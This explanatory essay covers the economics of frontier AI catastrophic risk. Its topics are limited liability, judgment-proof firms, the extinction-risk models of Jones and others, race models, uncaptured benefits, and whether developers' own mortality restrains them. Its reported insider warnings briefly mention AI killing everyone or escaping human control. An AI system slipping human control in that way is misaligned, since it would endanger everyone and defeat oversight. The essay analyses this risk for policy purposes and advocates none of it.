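# Private gains and public catastrophic losses in frontier AI development

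## How a company can keep the gains from a risk and pass on the losses

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their investors, founders and many of their staff own shares that could rise in value without limit if the technology succeeds. If it goes badly wrong, much of the harm would fall on people who own no part of these companies and never agreed to the venture. Catastrophic harm here means anything from mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage to human extinction. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5 percent, and Anthropic has warned its investors of existential risk.

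This split comes from ordinary company law and isn't unique to AI. Oil drillers, chemical plants and nuclear utilities have all operated under it. Lawyers and economists worked out most of the theory in the 1980s, long before anyone applied it to software.

### Shares and limited liability

A share is part of the ownership of a company. Its holder has a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid its suppliers, staff and lenders, and anyone who has won damages against it in court. A lender gets back a fixed sum with interest however well the business does, while shareholders get all the rest, so a share can rise to many times its original value.

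Limited liability caps shareholders' losses at what they invested. Someone who pays $100 for stock risks only that $100 (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985, *Limited Liability and the Corporation*). If the company owes more than it owns, its creditors cannot go after the shareholders' houses and savings. In rare cases, however, courts "pierce the corporate veil" and make shareholders pay.

Limited liability leaves some debts unpaid, but it also lets large numbers of strangers fund a large venture together, which is a good reason to have it. Without it, a saver who put $5,000 into a railway would risk all her property and would have to watch the managers closely. She would have to watch the other shareholders too, because the poorer they were, the more of any court judgment she would have to pay. A share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, so it could have no single market price.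 Spreading her money over fifty companies, which normally reduces risk, would make her liable for the debts of all fifty. Managers would also turn down uncertain projects that were worth doing. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that limited liability removes these problems, and that companies would write it into their contracts if the law did not supply it. Training a frontier model is the kind of project that benefits, because it takes enormous sums and may fail.

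The argument works best for people who deal with the company by choice. A bank can charge a shaky firm more interest, but someone the firm poisons had no chance to negotiate. Easterbrook and Fischel concede that such involuntary creditors bear a risk without being paid for it, though they think companies' own reasons to insure keep that risk small. In 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman attacked limited liability on this ground in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (torts are civil wrongs, such as negligent injury). They pointed out that a company can be a good investment for its owner even when its net value to society is negative, because other people bear some of its costs. They wanted each shareholder to pay for torts in proportion to their holding. They admitted that the question depended on facts the available evidence could not settle, and claimed only that defenders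 of limited liability now had the burden of proof.

### Owing more than one can pay

Limited liability caps what shareholders owe. The company itself owes all the damages a court awards against it, but it can pay only what it has. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay all it owes judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard account of how such a party behaves. An injurer with $30,000 who faces a possible judgment of $100,000 will treat it just like a judgment of $30,000, since either one would take everything the injurer has.

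Let *x* be the cost of the care an injurer takes, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. Suppose the injurer must pay for any harm whether careful or not (strict liability), but has assets *y* that are smaller than *L*. It can lose at most *y* in an accident, so if it considers only its average costs, it minimises *x + p(x)y*. Reducing the probability of an accident therefore saves the injurer less than it saves society, and the injurer takes less care than is best for society.

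The same substitution distorts the decision whether to engage in the activity at all. If the activity brings a benefit *b*, the injurer goes ahead whenever *b* exceeds *x + p(x)y*, but should do so only when *b* exceeds *x + p(x)L*. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. The utility may be wrong to build the plant, and may also spend too little on safety once it has.

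Economists use the term moral hazard for taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. The term usually comes up in discussions of insurance, but Friedman observes that judgment-proofness is the same thing, except that the public takes the insurer's place and receives no premium. The unpaid part of the harm is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a decision and does not appear in the decision-maker's accounts. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI, alongside higher electricity bills near data centres and the displacement of workers.

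### An invented example

A hypothetical company worth $1 trillion is considering a project with a 98 percent chance of gaining it $200 billion and a 2 percent chance of causing $50 trillion of harm. If the harm occurs, the victims take everything the company has.

| | Shareholders | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Success (98%) | +$200 billion | +$200 billion |
| Catastrophe (2%) | −$1 trillion | −$50 trillion |
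| Expected result | +$176 billion | −$804 billion |
| Benefit of halving the 2% | $12 billion | $502 billion |

The expected result weights each outcome by its probability. For shareholders that is $196 billion from the chance of success less $20 billion from the chance of losing the company. For society the $196 billion is the same, but the chance of catastrophe costs $1 trillion. (The company's payment to the victims only moves money from one group to another, so the society column does not count it again.)

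Now suppose that engineers offer a $100 billion precaution that would cut the chance of catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. It would be worth $12 billion to shareholders, with $10 billion coming from a one-point lower chance of losing $1 trillion and $2 billion from a one-point higher chance of the $200 billion gain. A company maximising its share price would not pay $100 billion for that benefit, although the precaution would be worth $502 billion to society. Even with the precaution, the project would leave society about $402 billion worse off in expectation, so the right decision is not to start it.

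The company would have to be worth about $9.8 trillion, nearly ten times its actual size, before the project stopped being profitable for shareholders and the company's own interest led it to the right decision.

Shavell found that a negligence rule, under which an injurer who took proper care owes nothing, gives sharper incentives than strict liability. It does help here, but not by enough. If the precaution freed the company from all liability, it would be worth $22 billion to shareholders, still far short of its price. Full insurance would do better on paper. A fair premium against a 2 percent chance of $50 trillion is $1 trillion, the value of the whole company, and a company that had to pay it would drop the project. It would never buy such a policy unprompted, since 98 percent of the premium would go on losses it would not otherwise bear. Nor could it, since commercial cover for a single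 company tops out at around $20 billion by the estimate of Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

The table's society column counts the company's profit as the only benefit, although customers often get more value from a product than they pay for it. That surplus is also an externality, and a company that cannot capture it may be too cautious. To bring society's expected result up to zero, the uncaptured benefit in the successful case would have to reach about $820 billion. A technology that might cure common diseases could conceivably produce that much. Whether private developers take too much risk therefore depends on how the benefits they don't capture compare with the harms they don't pay for.

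### What unlimited liability would change

Limited liability is only part of the problem, and abolishing it would not change the shareholders' decision in this example. If they had another $5 trillion between them in houses, savings and other investments, and a new law let victims claim all of it, they would stand to lose $6 trillion in a catastrophe. Their expected gain would fall from $176 billion to $76 billion, so they would still go ahead.

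Hansmann and Kraakman, who proposed unlimited liability for shareholders, acknowledged that it "merely pushes back the limits on liability" to the point where the shareholder goes bankrupt. How much the reform achieves therefore depends on the size of the disaster. For scale, Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion might just about be able to pay for a disaster the size of Katrina, so ordinary damages can deter it from causing one, provided that courts find it liable. If the harm is a few trillion dollars, limited liability does prevent victims from collecting money that shareholders have, and removing it would help. But once the harm exceeds everything that the company and its owners possess, some of it will go uncompensated even without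 limited liability. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, liken frontier AI to nuclear power because both could cause harms that exceed any industry's ability to compensate. In the extreme case, human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim or hear one.

### Whether companies behave this way

The theory predicts that companies with less to lose will be less careful, and polluting industries provide decent evidence for this. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2019) examines the effects of *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling that narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's toxic sites. Courts in some parts of the country had already applied a narrow rule, so plants there served as a comparison group. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection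 raised their ground emissions by about 5 to 9 percent relative to the others, although their production did not rise. Pollution-reducing changes to the production process fell by 15 to 17 percent. The effects were concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as we would expect if companies were less careful because someone else would pay for the cleanup.

Texas has tried to make oil and gas drillers cover more of the losses they cause. According to the American Economic Association, a 2001 law required them to buy private insurance against damages beyond their own assets. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their production fell. Most of that production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost drilling stopped, and it may never have been worth its cost to society.

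These are small or weak firms doing local damage, and the lesson may not carry over to some of the richest companies in the world. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, considered which frontier developers a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt. In Trout's judgment, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would survive it easily, several start-ups plausibly would not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors. (His figures are from 2025, when he put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion; Anthropic reported $17 billion for a single quarter in its securities filing of November 2026.) Trout concluded, to his surprise, that judgment-proofness is not the main problem with the industry's incentives. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep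 $20 billion in cash against accidents. He thinks the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders matter at least as much.

Trout chose $20 billion because he was writing about insurance, and that is roughly the most that insurance will cover. Against a loss of $16 trillion, let alone $50 trillion, every company on his list is judgment-proof. His point about motives is stronger, because the arithmetic above describes a financial incentive, and people who believe they are deciding the future of humanity may respond more strongly to other motives. Some of those motives also encourage risk-taking, though. Friedman argues that the race makes the problem worse, since a developer that diverts computing power and money to safety risks falling behind one that does not.

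### Too much risk, or an unfair split

The objection so far has been that the split is inefficient, because it leads companies to take risks whose harms to society outweigh their benefits. Many people who object to the split also think it unfair for a few to profit from a risk that endangers everyone, and they would think so even if the risk were worth taking.

Changing one number in the example separates the inefficiency complaint from the unfairness complaint. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent, society's expected gain is about $150 billion, and someone who cares only about the total should want the project to go ahead. The shareholders' expected gain is roughly $199 billion, while everyone else's expected loss is roughly $49 billion. The inefficiency complaint no longer applies, but the change does not affect the strength of the unfairness complaint.

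A remedy can also correct a company's incentives without spreading gains and losses more evenly, or the reverse. Faivre and Cen distinguish taxes that correct harmful activity, by making companies pay for the harm they cause, from taxes that redistribute uneven costs and gains. A tax equal to the expected unpaid harm would give the company the right incentive to be careful, even if the government spent the revenue on something that didn't help the people at risk. If those people received free shares in the company, they would get part of its gains, but its managers would still be trying to raise the share price and would have no more reason than before to buy the $100 billion precaution.

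## How much extinction risk is worth taking: Charles Jones's model and the private developer

Saying that companies take too much risk requires a standard for how much is right. That standard was easy to find for the hypothetical company because its catastrophe had a price of $50 trillion, but human extinction has no obvious price. Economists can still ask how large a chance of dying people would accept in return for becoming richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), by Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, asks that question about humanity as a whole. A journal published the paper in 2024.

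### The planner's stopping time

Jones imagines a planner who decides for everybody, wants to maximize total well-being, and must choose how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption (what people spend on goods and services) at a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption per person has grown by a factor of *e^(gT)*, and the probability that humanity has survived is *e^(−δT)*. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, after which the survivors' consumption stays constant forever. *T* is therefore closer to a measure of how heavily society uses AI than to calendar time.

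One more year of AI brings a gain of *g*, as a fraction of a year's consumption. The expected loss is the annual extinction risk, *δ*, times *v*, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, or about $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is around $40,000, so *v* is about 6. The planner keeps using AI until *δ* times *v* equals *g*. Population size and the planner's discount rate don't affect this stopping point, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

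As people grow richer *v* rises, since they have more to lose and less need of extra money. How fast it rises depends on the utility function, the formula that turns consumption into well-being. Jones starts with log utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If death counts as zero and *v* now stands for today's value of 6, well-being after *T* years is *v + gT*, and the planner maximises

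*e^(−δT) × (v + gT)*.

The slope of this expression is *e^(−δT) × [g − δ(v + gT)]*, which is zero when

*T = 1/δ − v/g*.

Jones takes *g* to be 10 percent, five times the American economy's growth rate over the past 150 years. With *δ* at 1 percent, *T* is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Over that time consumption rises 55-fold, and the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of human extinction, since the chance of surviving is *e^(−0.4)*, or about 67 percent.

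That result is less robust than it sounds. Expected well-being at the 40-year optimum is 6.7, against 6 for never running the AI, a gain of about 12 percent. Stopping after 20 years would achieve nearly four-fifths of that gain at an 18 percent risk. If *δ* is 2 percent instead of 1, the formula gives 50 − 60, which is negative, so the planner never runs the AI. The planner runs it only if *δ* is below *g/v*, or about 1.7 percent a year. Jones says that he made up both values of *δ*, and nobody can currently measure the risk precisely enough to tell them apart.

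### Money has a ceiling and lifespan does not

Log utility has no upper limit, so enough money can make up for almost any danger. Most economists think the value of extra money falls faster than log utility implies. They describe how fast it falls with a number, *γ*, which is 1 for log utility and higher when the value falls faster. When *γ* is 2, Jones's formula for well-being becomes *7 − 1/c*, where *c* is consumption and equals 1 today. Well-being is therefore 6 today and can never pass 7, however rich people become. In this case the planner runs the AI for only 4.5 years, consumption rises by 57 percent, and the total risk of extinction is 4 percent. When *γ* is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2 percent.

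In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a one-time risk of extinction, taken when society adopts AI. If society refuses, the economy still grows at 2 percent a year, and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner would accept.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
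| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable extinction risk once well-being has a ceiling. When *γ* is 2, it would justify a risk of one in seven if the alternative were stagnation, but ordinary growth would deliver half of that benefit anyway, so the justified risk falls to 7 percent. Longer life raises the acceptable risk much more, because the ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years, which are the same kind of thing that extinction would destroy. If halving mortality raised life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, people who would accept a 5 percent risk to become rich would accept 29 percent to become rich and live twice as long.

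The results are strangest when the planner gives more weight to the distant future. Without any medical benefit, the acceptable risk shrinks. For *γ* of 2 and infinite consumption, it drops from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves mortality, it rises to 91 percent, because Jones's planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive, and longer lives mean more people alive at any time. He gives a simpler case in which doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, so such a planner would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction to achieve it. These figures deserve little weight if extra people in one possible future don't make up for the loss of everyone in another. Jones points out that his planner sees no difference between a tenth of the population dying for certain and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, and that many people think the second is worse.

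Jones also leaves out the option of waiting while engineers make AI safer. Waiting could matter a lot, because in his formula, cutting *δ* from 2 percent to 1 percent changes the best choice from never using AI to using it for 40 years.

### What a company would count

These models have no shareholders. Suppose a company replaced the planner, and its profits grew in step with the economy until extinction ended them. Its expected profit would be proportional to *e^(−δT) × e^(gT)*, which keeps rising with *T* as long as the growth rate *g* exceeds the yearly extinction risk *δ*. With growth at 10 percent, the company would run the AI at any yearly extinction risk below 10 percent and never choose to stop. The log-utility planner would not start running it if the risk were above 1.7 percent.

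This company loses everything it has if the world ends, so limited liability plays no part here. The company counts fewer things as losses than the planner does, because it values people only as customers. It also values each extra dollar of profit as much as the one before. In Jones's terms, its *v* is always 1, while the planner's starts at 6 and rises. The company's share of the gains doesn't change its best choice either, because if it keeps a fiftieth of the growth, it also has a fiftieth as much to lose.

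A real company's owners would die in an extinction too, which may restrain them. But in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, Jones observes that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. This is slightly puzzling under his own model, where *v* rises with consumption, so billionaires should be the most cautious. Rich founders who press ahead must either think the danger is lower than other people do or want something that consumption doesn't measure.

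*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) compares a private developer's decision to release an AI system with a social planner's. A single developer sells the system to identical households at the highest price they will pay. Each sale does some harm to every household, including those that did not buy the system. The developer releases it if the price of a licence exceeds the harm that the sale does to the developer, whereas the planner counts the harm to everyone. In a country of a million households, a developer who suffers as much as one household therefore counts about a millionth of the harm.

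Guerreiro and colleagues also consider developers who are more optimistic about the danger than everyone else. The usual remedy, a tax equal to the harm actually done, would correct a developer's incentives if everyone agreed on the risk, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little tax and still releases too widely. Guerreiro and colleagues favour compulsory trials on a limited number of users, after which a regulator decides on general release.

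In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how fast a new technology should be adopted, focusing more on the companies that adopt AI across the economy than on those that build it. In their model, every industry can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be larger the more powerful the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so waiting has some benefit.

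In their example, they assume a 20 percent chance of a coming disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. They also assume that damage would run from one to five times an industry's output, and that half the industries that have adopted the new technology could not go back to the old one. The best path then takes about 40 years to reach every industry when the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years when it adds 1.8 points. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because a more capable technology does more damage, and because a short delay sacrifices little when the long-run benefits are so large.

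Private firms in this model keep all the output but bear only part of the damage, so they adopt the technology too soon. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a firm that bears the square root of the social damage, so when the harm is four times output, the firm bears only twice output. Their equations then put full adoption at roughly 30 years in the first case and 40 in the second, which is one or two decades early. Industries can also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation, which may be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for a social media platform. In that case, the industry that should wait longest has little reason to wait.

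These disasters are recoverable, at least in part, and nobody in the model has to beat a rival.

### Racing

A developer that would stop if it were alone may not stop when others are close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for all the teams. The model also includes a level of "enmity" between teams, where 0 means a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 means a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

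When no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ/(en)*, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here *μ* is the top of the skill range, *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. If *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams choose 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. Cutting enmity to one half lowers that chance to 20 percent.

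Under the same assumptions, knowledge of skill raises the risk with two teams from zero to 33 percent if each team learns only its own skill, and to 42 percent if everyone's skill is public, because a leader with a rival just behind it has reason to cut corners.

In this model the teams suffer the disaster in full and there are no bystanders, so the danger comes entirely from the teams wanting to be first. Ownership still matters because it affects enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning. A founder whose fortune is in one company loses most of the prize if another company wins, while an investor with equal stakes in all of them has much less reason to care which one wins.

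*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a starker conclusion. Two competitors can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, at a cost of *I*. Deployment goes safely with probability *π*, in which case whoever went first wins a prize *V*. If it goes wrong, each competitor loses *D*, whoever deployed. Being first is therefore worth *πV − (1−π)D − I*, and being second is worth *−(1−π)D*. Because the expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, it doesn't affect the choice between them, and each competitor will go first if *πV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

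Suppose that deployment costs $1 trillion and is 90 percent likely to go safely, and that a failure would cost each competitor $50 trillion. Going first is better than going second if the prize exceeds $1.1 trillion, but it has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds $6.7 trillion. The two competitors can expect a combined gain only if the prize exceeds $12.2 trillion. Tan calls the range between $1.1 trillion and $6.7 trillion the "suicide region", because both sides race to deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The-problem is worse when a developer believes it is safer than its rival. If it puts its own chance of success at 90 percent and its rival's at 85 percent, it would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing.

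The cancellation of *D* depends on the strong assumption that someone will deploy at the same time and with the same danger whether or not you do. If holding back gave the world even a few more years of safety research, *D* would count again. Tan's threshold for society is also too low, because it adds up only the two competitors' losses, and most people who would die in an AI catastrophe are not competing to build AGI.

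*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, each additional firm pushes the others towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, the risk of doom makes the expected value of winning negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

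This model leaves more room for restraint than Tan's. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can benefit. That would explain why the heads of AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. Rules that bind everyone relieve each firm of competitive pressure it cannot escape alone. The model also complicates the case for a popular remedy, restricting access to computing power. When there are only a few firms, giving each of them more resources can reduce the risk, because they spend some of the extra on safety.

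### The benefits a developer does not keep

Economists who study innovation usually worry about the opposite mistake, that companies will be too cautious because they cannot capture some of the benefits of their innovations. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, warn that heavy regulation of AI would make this problem worse.

The best-known measure of those uncaptured benefits comes from William Nordhaus of Yale University, who estimated in 2004 that innovators capture about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains that the figure covers American business outside farming since the Second World War. Innovators keep about 7 percent at first, but their share then declines. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) added estimates for major industries and again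 found that the innovators' share was tiny.

The papers that find firms moving too fast mostly assume that developers capture all the benefits of their technology, so firms can err only by taking too much risk. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms keep everything they produce. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer charges users the full value of the product.

To put both effects together, suppose that a developer keeps a share *a* of the benefits of a project and bears a share *h* of the expected harm. Society should want the project if the benefits exceed the harm. The developer wants it if *a* times the benefits exceeds *h* times the harm. When *h* is smaller than *a*, it will go ahead with some projects that do more harm than good, and when *h* is larger, it will turn down some that are worth doing. (Development costs push towards caution, since the developer pays all of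 them.)

The hypothetical company worth $1 trillion would pay for 2 percent of a $50 trillion catastrophe, which is close to Nordhaus's share of 2.2 percent. If its $200 billion gain were 2.2 percent of the total, a success would be worth about $9.1 trillion to the world. The project's expected value to the world would then change from a loss of $804 billion to a gain of nearly $8 trillion. If the company keeps more than about one fifth of the total gain, the world is better off without the project.

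The risk of extinction shifts the balance back toward too much risk-taking. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 340 million Americans alone would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. The company could bear about 0.03 percent of that, far less than the 2.2 percent of the benefits it keeps. A 2 percent chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $68 trillion, several times the possible gain. The traditional worry about too little innovation is therefore more convincing when the worst case is an accident that a large company could substantially pay for than when it is human extinction. Medicine is the exception, because if AI could halve mortality, most of the benefit would go to people who paid little for it, and Jones's table suggests that they might accept a considerable risk to get it.

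The 2.2 percent figure is doubtful for AI because it is an average over decades of ordinary innovations, most of which competitors could copy. The race models assume a winner that rivals can't catch, and such a winner might keep much more of the value it creates. As a rough check, a company that the stock market values at $1 trillion would have to create about $45 trillion in value if it kept only 2.2 percent. Investors may expect that, they may expect the company to keep a far larger share, or they may be wrong. Nordhaus examined a similar puzzle in the internet boom. He showed that if the new firms could keep 90 percent of the value they created, their worth would rise by about $6 trillion, close to what stock markets had added between 1995 and 2000. His own estimates did not support a share anywhere near 90 percent.

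Competition can also make firms too cautious. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that rivalry sometimes makes firms rush to deploy and sometimes makes them hold back so that they can learn from a rival's experiments for free.

Even a developer that keeps very little of the benefit has too little reason to spend on safety. Benefits the developer doesn't capture are a reason to build AI, but they also make it more valuable to build it carefully, because a catastrophe would destroy them. If success is worth $9.1 trillion to the world, halving the hypothetical company's 2 percent risk is worth $591 billion to society, up from $502 billion, but still only $12 billion to the shareholders.

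*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) examines how much a whole society should spend on such precautions. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5 percent of national income a year, if the money reduced the risk. In most of the cases Jones tried, it was worth spending at least 1 percent a year, even with no value placed on future generations.

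## Developers who would die too

Human extinction would kill the people who own and run AI companies along with everyone else. Limited liability protects shareholders' savings from the company's creditors, but it wouldn't protect their lives. The complaint about private gains and public losses therefore seems to fail in the worst case, because founders, staff and investors would lose everything, including their families. That prospect would frighten them at least as much as any fine or damages award could. They may even have more to fear than most people, since they also have wealth and comfort to lose.

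People who make this argument in online debates sometimes add that the heads of these companies know the technology better than almost anyone, so if they keep developing it, they must think their chance of dying is small.

### What the builders say about the danger

Several AI developers have said publicly that the danger is not small. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Fortune (2023) that the risk of AI going wrong was "maybe 10% or 20%". By September 2025 he put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The same article cites Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20 percent and reports that Google's Sundar Pichai said he was optimistic but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high".

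On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.) His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private.

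Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two colleagues who were staying at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

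Critics suspect that AI companies talk about doom to make their products look powerful. That is harder to believe of Coxon, who told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but that he feared what the race would force it to do later.

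Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control, so Amodei's 25 percent is not a forecast of his own death. Hubinger and Marks work on safety and may worry more than their colleagues do. Among other experts, Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Even so, Hubinger's figure is explicitly about everyone dying, and he still works at an AI company, so the fear of extinction that can lead people to quit evidently doesn't have that effect on everyone.

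### How much risk one person would accept

Charles Jones's formulas for well-being, which he used to choose for humanity as a whole, can also show what a purely selfish person would accept. Jones did not publish the figures below; they come from applying his formulas to one individual at a time. If death counts as zero, a gamble is worth taking when the chance of surviving, times well-being after success, exceeds well-being today. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

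*1 − (well-being today ÷ well-being after success)*.

With log utility, well-being is *6 + ln c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of the average American's today. In Jones's version with a ceiling, it is *7 − 1/c*. If AI doubles an average person's consumption, well-being under the second formula rises from 6 to 6.5, and the acceptable risk is 1 − 6/6.5, or about 8 percent.

| Who gains, and how much | Log utility | With a ceiling |
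|---|---|---|
| Average person, consumption doubles | 10% | 8% |
| Average person, consumption rises a thousandfold | 54% | 14% |
| Person already 100 times richer, consumption doubles | 6% | 0.07% |
| Person already 100 times richer, consumption rises a thousandfold | 39% | 0.14% |

Suppose that success would double ordinary people's consumption and multiply a rich founder's by a thousand. With log utility, the founder would accept a 39 percent chance of extinction, while the public would accept only 10 percent. If utility has a ceiling, the founder would accept 0.14 percent and the public 8 percent, so by the public's standard the founder would be more than fifty times too cautious. Sharing the risk of death aligns people's interests only if they also stand to gain about the same amount. When their gains differ, who accepts more risk depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as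 people get richer. Anyone whose life AI would not improve should accept no risk.

The version with a ceiling is closer to what most economists believe, which helps the developers' defenders. But under that version, a rich founder who put the chance of extinction at 10 percent would be taking about seventy times the risk her own interests could justify, unless she wanted something money doesn't buy or thought stopping would not make her safer.

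### The other eight billion deaths

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who studies how liability law could restrain AI developers, gives a different answer in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He accepts that developers who destroyed the world would die too, but argues that this gives them less reason to be careful than they would have if the law could make them bear the loss of eight billion lives and all future civilization. He wants them to be as careful as they would be if they owned the world.

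This is right about precautions but not quite right about whether to build the technology. A selfish developer ignores both the deaths and the gains of eight billion other people. If everyone starts from the same level of consumption and AI would double it, her risk threshold is the same as everyone else's. A planner who added up everyone's well-being would also choose that threshold, because population size cancels out, as it did in Jones's model.

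A developer who would die in the catastrophe still has too little reason to pay for safety, because she bears the whole cost and everyone shares the benefit. At $10 million a life, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion to Americans alone. A founder who valued her own life at $100 billion, ten thousand times the usual figure, would pay at most $1 billion for that cut. If it required a $100 billion precaution, a hundred such founders would have to fund it together.

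Spreading ownership more widely could in theory help. If a million shareholders each valued their life at $10 million, that one-point cut in risk would be worth $100,000 to each of them, together just enough to cover the $100 billion. But they would have to consider their own survival when voting on the precaution, and managers who aim for a higher share price won't ask them to. The share price can't reflect the value of survival, because an investor who sells her shares benefits from a safer world as much as one who keeps them.

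There was a hint of this on September 14, 2026, when AI-related shares fell around the world after the leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development, according to a Reuters story reprinted as Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A slowdown that made everyone safer would also make those shareholders safer, but they could expect lower profits. One day's trading is weak evidence, as some investors may have sold because the warnings alarmed them.

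### The hope of a longer life

Success might bring developers longer lives as well as more money. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when *(1 − x) × 1,400* is greater than 40, so any risk below about 97 percent would be acceptable by this measure. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be one in three.

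A rich founder with little use for more money could therefore still have a selfish reason to accept a large risk. Unlike shares, the treatments might eventually reach everyone, in which case this motive would put developers less at odds with the public than money does. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to want superintelligence sooner than comfortable people do, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Amodei's urgency seems to have a similar source. Fortune (2025) reported that his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to about 95 percent within three or four years.

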